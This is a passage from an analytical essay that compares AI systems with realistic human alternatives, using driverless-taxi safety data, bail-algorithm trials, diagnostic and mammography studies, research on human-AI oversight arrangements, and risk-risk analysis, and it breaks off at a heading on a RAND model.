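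An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. American states that order interlocks for convicted drunk drivers have had fewer alcohol-related deaths, but that doesn't show what would happen if every car had one. Alcohol detection in all new cars would also face public suspicion. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responds to many social media posts about a supposed drunk-driving surveillance law.

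There is strong evidence that street design can make particular sites safer. For example, rebuilding an intersection as a roundabout sharply reduces serious crashes there, but the next intersection stays as dangerous as before. The total benefit depends on how many intersections a city can afford to rebuild.

| Option | Measured effect | Adoption so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | 82% fewer injury crashes per mile (Waymo) | About 0.3% of driving in the areas studied | Time needed to grow |
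| Public transport | About a tenth of the casualties per mile, for passengers | Trips down 27% from 2014 to 2024 | Cost |
| Basic automatic braking | 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes | Nearly all new cars | Old cars still on the road |
| Speed limiters | No crash figure from the US trials yet | Trials | Political support |
| Alcohol interlocks | Fewer alcohol-related deaths when ordered for offenders | Convicted drivers | Political support for wider use |
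| Safer street design | Large reductions at rebuilt sites | Site by site | Cost and time |

Nobody can rank these options from the second column alone, because the effects are in different units and apply to different people.

### Is "safer than humans" too low a bar?

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* responded to the insurers' study in July 2026 by calling "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unlivable standard". Crash rates don't measure traffic, or how often cars park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The article concludes that investing in transit would save more lives with fewer side effects.

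Streetsblog makes a fair argument in comparing driverless cars with transit as the best feasible alternative, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusion. It says that transit "vastly outperforms cars, autonomous and not, on safety", and supports this with Litman's tenfold difference between drivers and transit passengers. But Litman was comparing transit with ordinary cars. If driverless cars prevent 80% or 90% of injuries, most of that difference disappears.

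The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, took the opposite view of the same study. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, says in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that "progress, not perfection" must be the standard, given that human drivers kill more than 36,000 Americans a year. He is responding to people who want driverless cars never to crash, but he doesn't address Streetsblog's preference for more buses and trains.

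A better reply is that a city can have both public transit and driverless taxis. Waymo's cars are privately funded, so banning them wouldn't free any money for buses. The city should therefore compare having both with having transit alone.

That comparison depends on whose trips the taxis replace. Suppose car travel in a hypothetical city injures 1,000 people a year. Per passenger mile, driverless taxis injure 80% fewer people than ordinary cars, and buses injure 90% fewer. If the taxis replace 10% of car travel, they prevent 80 injuries a year. If they carry the same number of people the same distance, but half of those people would have taken the bus, they prevent 40 injuries among former car travelers and add 5 among former bus riders, for a net reduction of 35. Driving without passengers would lower both figures, and a transit agency that lost enough fares might cut service for its remaining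 riders.

Supporters of driverless cars also reply that the other measures have been slow to arrive and that people get hurt while a city waits. Transit and the strict braking rule have indeed been slow, but so have driverless cars. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

Streetsblog's argument is a good reason to spend public money on transit before driverless cars, and to charge taxis for driving empty. It would justify keeping driverless cars out of the city only if doing so led to more transit, or if the cars would otherwise draw so many passengers from buses that the city became less safe.

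### When the alternative is worse than average, or nobody

The realistic alternative can also be much worse than the average. Outside a bar at two in the morning, the alternative to a self-driving car may be a drunk driver. An AI that gets 12% of benefit claims wrong would be worse than officials who average 10%, but better than temporary staff at a remote branch who get 18% wrong. The benefits office could reasonably use the AI only at that branch, unless it can send better staff there.

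For such cases, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed asking whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than "the best available human that is actually able to help in a particular situation" (*The Best Available Human Standard*, One Useful Thing, October 2023). In one of his examples, an experienced co-founder would give better business advice than an AI, but most people with an idea for a company don't have one.

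Mollick writes of education, health care and mental health, "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." Mollick didn't think the AI systems of 2023 could do any of these jobs well or safely, and wanted experts to study the systems quickly because people were already using them. That judgment was about models such as GPT-4 and is out of date, but the test of comparing AI with the best available human doesn't depend on it.

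A lawyer who costs too much is not a feasible alternative to an AI, even if there are plenty of lawyers in town. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, McNeilly describes a dispute among homeowners over how to divide the cost of repaving their road. Legal advice would have cost him about as much as the paving, so he asked an AI. He makes exceptions for air safety, nuclear power and criminal sentencing, where he thinks the stakes are too high to tolerate much error. High stakes alone don't justify these exceptions, because mistakes by a bad human alternative also do more harm when more is at stake. A better reason, in the case of air safety, is that airlines already pay for well-trained pilots and several layers of checks, so an AI would have to beat a very good alternative.

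Some people with nobody to ask still do fine. Suppose 1,000 people have a worrying symptom and no doctor, and 50 of them are in danger. Without advice, 30 of the 50 get to a hospital in time. With an AI's advice, 45 would, which saves 15 people from harm. But the AI also advises the other 950, and might tell some of them to stop taking a medicine they need. If it harms more than 15 of them, the group would have been better off on the whole without it. A tenant with no lawyer faces the same problem if an AI writes a good defence but gives the wrong deadline for filing it.

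In most of these uses, the AI also only gives advice. The patient can ignore what it suggests, and Mollick considers experiments with coaching and business advice manageable partly because people still make the decisions. Evidence that an AI adviser is better than no adviser doesn't show that the AI should write prescriptions without anyone's approval.

Mollick's test covers only the people who can help now. A nurse on a telephone line, a legal aid office or a clearer court form might work better than the AI, and somebody may be able to provide one. Whether providing it is realistic depends on the same five tests. Training doctors takes years, but letting nurses prescribe may need only a change in the law.

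In the example, if the AI's advice hurts 10 of the 950, the AI harms 15 of the 1,000 people, compared with 20 if they have no help. Suppose the health ministry could open a nurse line in a year, and this would reduce the total to 8. Someone who is ill tonight should use the AI, because the nurse line doesn't exist yet. But when the ministry plans the next ten years of care, it should compare the AI with the nurse line, which on these figures would result in less harm.

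## Comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together

People who don't trust an AI to decide by itself often propose keeping a "human in the loop", someone who approves or overrules what the AI recommends. This person can correct the AI's mistakes, but can also approve them or overrule the AI when it is right, so adding a person doesn't necessarily improve on the AI alone. A human-AI arrangement, meaning any division of a decision between a person and an AI system, is therefore a separate option with its own error rate.

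Nobody can work out the error rate of people and AI together from their separate error rates. In the benefits office, officials get 10% of claims wrong and the AI gets 6% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 60 of the year's 10,000 claims, and at least one of them will be wrong on 1,540. Officials who saw the AI's answers would make 60 mistakes if they always settled on the right answer when the two disagreed, and 1,540 if they always settled on the wrong one. Real officials fall somewhere in between, so the office has to measure how many mistakes they make when working with the AI.

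### Bail and the missing outcomes

In bail decisions, it is hard to measure how well judges and an AI decide even separately. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Whether jailing someone was a mistake depends on what they would have done if released, but courts learn the outcome only for defendants the judge releases. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

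The problem can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose judges jail defendants who make threats in court, and the files don't mention the threats. An algorithm trained on released defendants has data only on the calm ones, so it rates everyone with a similar file as safe. Court records won't show the mistake, because the judges kept the dangerous defendants in jail.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this using records from New York City. Some judges there release more people than others, and chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

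In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss it. The researchers have the algorithm choose 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, which leaves 800 released, the same number as under the strict judge. Because all 900 were in fact released, the researchers know which of them missed court. If 60 of the algorithm's 100 did, then so did 120 of the remaining 800, which is 20% fewer than the strict judge's 150. The method can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, because the researchers have no outcomes for the people that judge jailed.

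To estimate the gain for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues needed outcomes for jailed defendants, which they estimated from released defendants with similar files. They then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first. The algorithm could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The study calls these failures "crime", and they were the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.

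The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%. Mullainathan, a co-author, later said that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge can treat similar cases differently from day to day.

The citywide figures depend on the estimates for jailed defendants, but the comparison between lenient and strict judges doesn't, and it also favoured the algorithm. A bigger limitation is that the simulation had the algorithm make the decisions. Courts that use algorithms normally show the judge a score and let the judge decide, and the New York figures can't show how well that works.

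### A trial of all three systems

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a way to compare a judge alone, an algorithm alone and a judge with the algorithm's advice in a single experiment. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature or demands cash bail. In a random half of cases, they gave the judge a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The arrestees didn't know whether the judge had seen the score, so the score could affect their behavior only by changing the judge's decision.

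The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, or demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Court records show only the first kind, but the random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the score changes the number of the second.

Suppose each half of the experiment has 1,000 arrestees. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who don't, and demands bail from the other 250. With the score, the figures are 620, 140 and 240. Because the arrestees were split at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 more of them with the score, and so must have demanded bail needlessly from 20 fewer. We don't know how many needless bail decisions the judge made in either half, but we know that the score prevented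 20. It also prevented 10 mistaken releases, for a total of 30 fewer mistakes.

In this trial the algorithm never decided a case by itself, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the breakdown.

| Share of cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
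| Judge released, score recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge demanded bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and score both chose bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

In the second row, the arrestee's later behaviour shows who was right. In the third row, nobody can tell who was right, so the researchers calculated the best and worst cases for the algorithm. Without the score, the judge demanded bail from 89 people whom the score would have released. The algorithm was right about all 89 if they would all have behaved, and wrong about all 89 if none would have. This uncertainty alone leaves a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference between the judge's and the algorithm's error rates, though the other half of the experiment narrows it.

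Seeing the score made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but had no significant effect on needless bail or mistaken releases. Even in its best case, the algorithm alone would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The researchers found no clear difference between the two in mistaken releases.

Whether the algorithm is worse overall therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The results favour the judge if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and they didn't favour the algorithm at any weighting the researchers tried.

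The best way the researchers found to combine the two was to show the judge the score only when several risk factors were high, which lowered the error rate by just one percentage point. When they replaced the score with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, it was also harsher than the judge. But Llama 3 saw only the score's inputs, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

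The trial's results are still provisional. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method.

### Why the two bail studies point different ways

The most important difference is how strict each algorithm was. Kleinberg and colleagues set theirs to jail as many people as the judges did, so it could improve on their decisions only by choosing better whom to jail. The Wisconsin algorithm came with its own cut-off and recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%.

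When the algorithm recommends bail for someone the judge releases, it is right only if that person goes on to commit a crime. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the extra strictness reduces mistakes only if more than half of these people commit a crime. Only about a quarter of all arrestees in the data did. An algorithm could rank people by risk better than the judge and still make more mistakes because its cut-off is too low.

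To test how well the Wisconsin algorithm predicts, researchers should raise its cut-off until it recommends bail as often as the judge demands it. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead kept the existing cut-off, because they were measuring what would happen if a county handed its decisions to the system as it stands. Their comparison may understate how well future versions would do, since a county can change a cut-off much more easily than it can improve its judges.

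The studies also differ in other ways. The New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Wisconsin one applies a fixed formula to a short list of facts. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly counted missed court dates, while the Wisconsin results above concern new crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. The Wisconsin researchers instead allowed for every possibility and accepted a less precise answer.

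The two results are compatible, because a well-trained algorithm may choose better than New York's judges while a harsher and simpler one does worse than a judge in Wisconsin. Neither result shows how New York's judges would have done with the New York algorithm's advice. A court that wants to know how its own judges would do with its algorithm's advice should run a trial like Wisconsin's.

### Doctors with and without their books

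In medicine, the correct diagnosis often becomes known eventually, so it is easier to score people and an AI on the same cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system uses a simulated panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in.

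*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Microsoft's diagnostic system. Microsoft tested both versions on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 2025 the human baseline was 21 British and American generalists, who had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out. In 2026 the researchers also tested physicians who could look things up, and added a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the newer results.

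| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no reference materials (2025) | 85% | 19.9% |
| Hard cases, no reference materials (2026) | 83% | 22% |
| Hard cases, with textbooks and online references (2026) | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% |

In 2025 MAI-DxO was right more than four times as often as doctors working without books or the internet. Against doctors who had both, it was right 2.3 times as often. The AI's score hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference comes from the baseline. The 2025 baseline was the opposite of an idealized human, since it took away help that doctors have every day. That may be a reasonable way to test what doctors know from memory, but it is a poor measure of how often they get a diagnosis wrong at work.

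Even the fairer baseline leaves out help from colleagues. EconoTimes notes that the study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. A general physician who can't diagnose a patient would normally refer them to a specialist, so for the hardest cases the status quo in a large hospital is probably better than 36%. Where no specialist is available, 36% may be about right.

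The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and the AI's lead there is still very large, at 33 percentage points instead of 47. However, all the cases were simulations, so the study measured how often the system identified the disease, not whether patients recovered. The study also estimated the cost of tests, and a cheaper version of MAI-DxO still got 81% of the hard cases right.

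None of these scores is for a physician using MAI-DxO. Microsoft is planning a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it will also measure the AI and the doctors separately, comparing the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

Advice to doctors often overlooks the difference between how well AI does alone and how well doctors do with its help. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. The article recommends treating such models as an addition to the doctor's judgement until trials on future patients confirm the results. That caution about letting the AI decide alone is sensible, but evidence that the AI beats doctors doesn't show that it helps them.

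### Two radiologists, or fewer and an AI

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women measured people and an AI working together. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, two read those with the highest scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

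In a Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without it, who found 73.8%. This baseline was demanding because it already included a second opinion. In countries where only one radiologist reads each scan, the status quo may be worse and the AI's benefit larger, but it would save less of radiologists' time. In the Swedish trial's interim results, the AI had reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported.

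The 80.5% is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either at screening or before the next one. Finding more cancers at screening raises this share even if just as many women are diagnosed between screenings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Together, the published figures imply that for every 100 cancers in the group without the AI, 74 were found at screening and 26 between screenings. In an AI group of the same size, about 95 were found at screening and 23 between screenings, which is about 21 more at screening but only 3 fewer between. Some of the 18 extra cancers in the AI group were probably dangerous ones caught a round early, which is a benefit, but others might never have caused any trouble.

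Even so, the trial is good evidence for this arrangement, which matched or beat two radiologists with much less work. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting the AI read them alone.

### When people get an AI's advice

The Swedish arrangement did well partly because the AI also decided which scans needed two readers. Most human-AI arrangements are simpler. The AI gives advice, and a person accepts or rejects it.

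Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people helped by an AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI outperformed people. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

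Those experiments used older AI systems, so the averages may no longer hold. AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks, and if people still respond to advice as they did in the experiments, adding a person will lower accuracy more often than it used to.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens, using ten datasets in which people had judged skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Reluctance to use algorithms may be one reason. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong, they correctly kept their own answer 80% of the time. People mostly kept their first answer in both situations, and since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, this lost them more correct answers than it saved.

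Berger and colleagues found no clear sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad when the AI explained its advice.

### Asking the person and the AI separately

Berger and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The AI's answer is therefore adopted only if at least one person has independently reached the same conclusion.

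This arrangement can reach the right answer in three ways: the first person and the AI are both right, the first person and the tie-breaker are right, or the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If *h* is the chance that a person is right, *a* is the chance that the AI is right, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

In the benefits office, *h* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.94. The three terms are 0.846, 0.0486 and 0.0846, which add up to 0.979. The office would make about 208 mistakes a year, fewer than the 300 that even the unhurried official with the full file would make. A second official would have to look at 1,480 claims.

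This is too optimistic, because the formula assumes the tie-breaker is also right 90% of the time on disputed claims. Disputed claims tend to be the hard ones, and a claim that misleads one official will often mislead another. In Berger and colleagues' data, tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% where it was wrong.

The table shows what those rates would mean for the office, assuming that the first official's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and that officials who get advice respond to it as people did in the data.

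| Arrangement (invented office) | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|
| Officials alone | 1,000 |
| Officials who see the AI's advice | 788 |
| Separate judgements, tie-breakers as accurate as in the data | 619 |
| AI alone | 600 |
| Separate judgements, tie-breakers right 90% of the time | 208 |

The tasks in the data were harder than the office's claims, so with the office's tie-breakers the arrangement would probably make between 208 and 619 errors. The tie-breakers would have to be right in about 64% of disputes for the arrangement to beat the AI alone, and in about 70% to beat the existing proposal for second readers, which would make 500 errors. The office could measure their accuracy by having officials decide a few hundred disputed claims and then auditing the decisions.

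In all ten sets of real data, separate judgements were more accurate than advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They were less accurate than advice with explanations in three of sixteen comparisons, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. On that task, people alone were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so letting the AI decide would have been the best choice if only accuracy mattered.

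Two features of the comparison favour separate judgements. Berger and colleagues calculated the arrangement's results by pairing judgements that people had already made alone, rather than by using real tie-breakers. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care, or might guess what the AI had said. The arrangement also uses more labour, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the people who received advice worked alone. The comparison would be fairer if the same money were spent on a second opinion for people who get advice.

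Berger and colleagues acknowledge the cost and suggest reserving senior experts for the disputed cases. In their data, the people who were worst at the task benefited most. They gained 8 percentage points more from the arrangement than from advice, while the best gained 1.9 points more.

### Green's case against required oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee a government algorithm, usually without asking for evidence that the oversight works. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they fail to spot bad recommendations and override good ones. The requirement then does harm by reassuring everyone that a flawed system is safe to use and letting the agency and the supplier blame the person overseeing it.

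Green argues that an agency should first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan before the agency goes ahead. Green doesn't conclude that the algorithm should decide alone.

One reply is that someone has to answer for the decision. Berger and colleagues write that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. That is true, but accountability doesn't make the decisions more accurate. It is also unfair to blame someone who had two minutes per case and no realistic chance of finding the error.

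The Wisconsin trial provides a better reply. The judge who saw the score still rejected its recommendation in about a quarter of cases, and imposed unnecessary bail less often than the algorithm alone would have. The judge therefore prevented harm that the algorithm alone would have caused, but seeing the score did not improve on what the judge would have decided without it. Green's opponents can cite the first comparison and Green can cite the second, so policymakers who require oversight should specify what it is supposed to improve on.

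Oversight can also limit the damage if an AI turns out to be worse than expected. Suppose the benefits office's AI gets 14% of claims wrong instead of 6%. Alone, it would make 1,400 mistakes a year. If officials respond to its advice as people did in Berger and colleagues' data, they would make about 960, slightly fewer than the 1,000 they make without it. That figure depends entirely on officials continuing to think for themselves. If they are short of time and accept all of the AI's advice, the office will make 1,400 mistakes but will have recorded every decision as made by a person, which is what Green worries about.

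People who work with an AI may also lose the ability to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using an AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, measuring the doctors' skill only before they start using the AI will overstate how well they can check it later.

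The last reply is that without a requirement for oversight, agencies might let the algorithm decide alone. Green answers that without the reassurance of a human in the loop, agencies might not adopt some of these systems at all. The outcome probably varies by agency. An agency that has already signed the contract will run the AI anyway, so even weak oversight may help. But the promise of oversight may persuade an agency that is still deciding to buy a bad system.

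In either case, the office can test the oversight directly by slipping claims with known answers into the officials' normal workload, some with wrong advice from the AI, and counting how often the officials catch wrong advice and how often they overrule correct advice. If they catch hardly any of the errors, the office should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and compare the AI with the office's other options as if the AI were deciding alone. Overseeing general AI agents is harder because they can take many steps before anyone looks.

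## Counting the risks of refusing as well as the risks of granting

Safety measures can hurt people, including rules that stop an AI from deciding alone. If the benefits office refuses the AI, it avoids the AI's mistakes but keeps those of its officials, who make 400 more a year. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener set out a method, now usually called risk-risk analysis, for counting the harm on both sides of such a choice.

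The target risk is the risk that a measure is meant to reduce. A countervailing risk is the chance that the measure itself will cause harm, such as an upset stomach from taking aspirin for a headache. The same method applies whether the measure restricts an AI or grants it authority.

### Four types of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, gives examples from American fuel-economy rules. Cars that use less petrol are cheaper to run, so people drive more and cancel some of the saving, which is a risk offset. Carmakers also met the rules by making cars smaller, which made crashes more dangerous for the people inside.

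The examples in this table are invented, but the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier may be a real case of the transfer in the last column.

| Type | New harm | Example of restricting an AI | Example of granting it authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same kind, same people | A city bans driverless taxis to protect passengers, who then crash with human drivers | An AI corrects some errors in people's claims and makes others |
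| Substitution | Different kind, same people | Officials must approve every claim, so claimants get fewer wrong answers but wait weeks for money | An AI pays claimants sooner, but its supplier leaks their medical files |
| Transfer | Same kind, different people | A hospital moves radiologists to the night shift to check an AI, and they miss more bleeds in daytime patients | Doctors find more growths with an AI's help, but get worse at finding them in patients they examine without it |
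| Transformation | Different kind, different people | Staff must watch every violent video so that an AI can't wrongly delete any, and the work traumatizes them | An AI spares claimants a long wait, and officials lose their jobs |

Transfers and transformations are the easiest to overlook, because the people who bear the new risk often have no part in the decision. Graham and Wiener call this "omitted voice". People know whom to blame when a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian, but if a city bans the taxis and a human driver injures a pedestrian, the victim has no reason to connect the injury with the ban.

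Countervailing risks are also easy to overcount. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, discusses the claim that removing asbestos endangers the workers who do it. The countervailing risk is the danger of that work minus the danger the same people would face in their other jobs. In the same way, if human taxi drivers in a city would injure 100 people a year and driverless taxis would injure 20 on the same trips, the countervailing risk of banning the driverless taxis is 80 injuries a year.

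Wiener uses a hospital example to distinguish countervailing risks from costs. Treating one patient uses time and medicine that could have gone to another, which is a cost. Side effects are a countervailing risk, because a drug can have them even if the hospital has an unlimited free supply. Similarly, the fee for the office's AI is a cost, since the money could have gone towards second readers. The AI's wrong decisions are a countervailing risk, since they would harm claimants even if the supplier gave the AI away.

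A measure can cause many harms and still be justified. Wiener cites a study of more than 30,000 New York hospital records, which found that medical care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Nationwide, those rates implied more than 150,000 deaths a year, about three times as many as car and workplace accidents combined. Nobody proposed closing the hospitals, because far more people would suffer without them. Wiener rejects both "do no harm" and ignoring side effects, and recommends maximizing the difference between the risk a measure removes and the risk it adds. A count of AI incidents should likewise be compared with the harm that would occur if AI systems were refused autonomy.

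### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener adapted a diagram from economics to show how much of a trade-off between two risks is unavoidable. The vertical axis measures protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis protection against the countervailing risk. A downward-sloping curve, the risk protection frontier, joins the best combinations a society can achieve with its present resources and methods. A society on the curve can get more of one kind of protection only by giving up some of the other.

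Wiener illustrates this with airbags, using the government's figures for their record up to early 1997.

| Airbag | Lives saved | People killed | Lives saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's side | 1,500 | 19 drivers | 79 |
| Passenger's side | 164 | 32 children | 5 |

Both kinds of airbag saved more people than they killed. But combining them gives a ratio of about 33 lives saved per death, which obscures how much worse the passenger-side airbags did. Those airbags also saved mostly adults and killed children, so a net figure of 132 lives saved isn't enough to judge whether they were acceptable.

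Weaker or disconnected airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults, which is a move along the frontier. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat would protect both groups better, which shifts the whole frontier outward. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls such a change a "risk-superior move" and describes the eventual solution as a combination of smarter airbags and putting children in the back seat.

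Suppose the benefits office's AI makes 350 wrong refusals and 250 wrong payments a year. If the office tells it to require stronger evidence before refusing a claim, wrong refusals fall to 250 and wrong payments rise to 400. The total rises from 600 to 650, but this is still an improvement if a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. The change only moves the office along the frontier, because it trades one kind of error for the other. If instead the supplier fixes a fault in how the AI reads scanned payslips, and wrong refusals fall to 250 while wrong payments stay at 250, the frontier itself has shifted.

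The office may not already be on the frontier. If its officials make 600 wrong refusals and 400 wrong payments, the AI does better on both, so there is no trade-off between the two kinds of error. A shift in the frontier that exists only in a supplier's plans isn't an option yet. A regulator who approved the old passenger-side airbags because smart ones were coming would still have to count the children killed in the meantime.

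### Side benefits

Measures can have good side effects as well as bad ones. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), argue that people doing risk-risk analysis look only for the bad ones, which biases it against regulation. In one of their examples, American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors first used aspirin for pain and fever and later found that it helps prevent heart attacks.

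Rascoff and Revesz trace the bias to the method's history. The method gained influence in the United States during two campaigns against regulation, after the elections of 1980 and 1994, partly as a substitute for cost-benefit analysis where the law prohibited it. Esty's main complaint, in a review of the book, is that its advice to "treat the whole patient" is too abstract to be much use. Esty doesn't make the criticism about side benefits, and urges environmentalists to adopt the method, while reporting that they suspected risk analysis of being a back door to deregulation.

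Graham and Wiener considered side benefits in 1995 but expected them to be rarer than side harms. They argued that organized groups push risks onto people with no voice, while nothing similar pushes benefits onto them. They added that officials who noticed a side benefit would either seek political support in return for it or try to trim it.

Rascoff and Revesz reply that omitted voice explains only some countervailing risks. A group that wants a regulation also has a reason to choose one with side benefits, because the people who gain may become allies. And officials have little reason to spend time preventing accidental benefits. Their reply is convincing, but it shows only that side benefits needn't be rarer than countervailing risks, and it doesn't establish how common they are.

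Later evidence suggests that side benefits are often large enough to matter. In *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2020), Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues examined the major rules that the EPA issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. Side benefits were pivotal to the net-benefit calculation for nearly half of them. The share may be lower in other areas, because cutting one air pollutant often cuts another.

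Wiener answers that the 1995 book already said a full analysis should include both harms and side benefits. It did, and Rascoff and Revesz quote its mention of side benefits from one of the pages Wiener cites. But with this answer Wiener defends only the method in principle, not the prediction that side benefits would be rare or the analysts who left them out.

With AI, the bias can work in either direction, depending on which option people call "the measure". If a council considers banning driverless taxis and lists only the ban's side harms, such as more injuries by human drivers and fewer late-night rides, the ban looks reckless. If it considers licensing the taxis and lists only the licence's side harms, such as empty cars in traffic and lost bus fares, the licence looks reckless, even though the facts are the same. The council can avoid this by listing the harms and benefits of each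 option and checking that every item on one list has a counterpart on the other.

### From climate policy to AI

Much of the recent work on risk-risk analysis concerns solar radiation modification, reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. SRM360, a website about the subject, credits three levels of analysis to Wiener and two colleagues. The narrowest covers only the risks of the technology. The next compares a warming world that uses it with one that doesn't. The most thorough treats it as one of several policies, alongside cutting emissions and adapting to the heat, and allows for how people and governments would react. The second level roughly corresponds to using the status quo as the baseline, and the third to using the best feasible alternative.

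Work applying the method to AI itself is at an earlier stage. Wiener's publication list (2026) includes several papers on solar radiation modification and a forthcoming one, with K. Arden Rowell, on adaptive regulation "from Climate to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had quantified the risk of refusing one kind of AI nearly a decade earlier.

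### RAND's model of waiting for better cars

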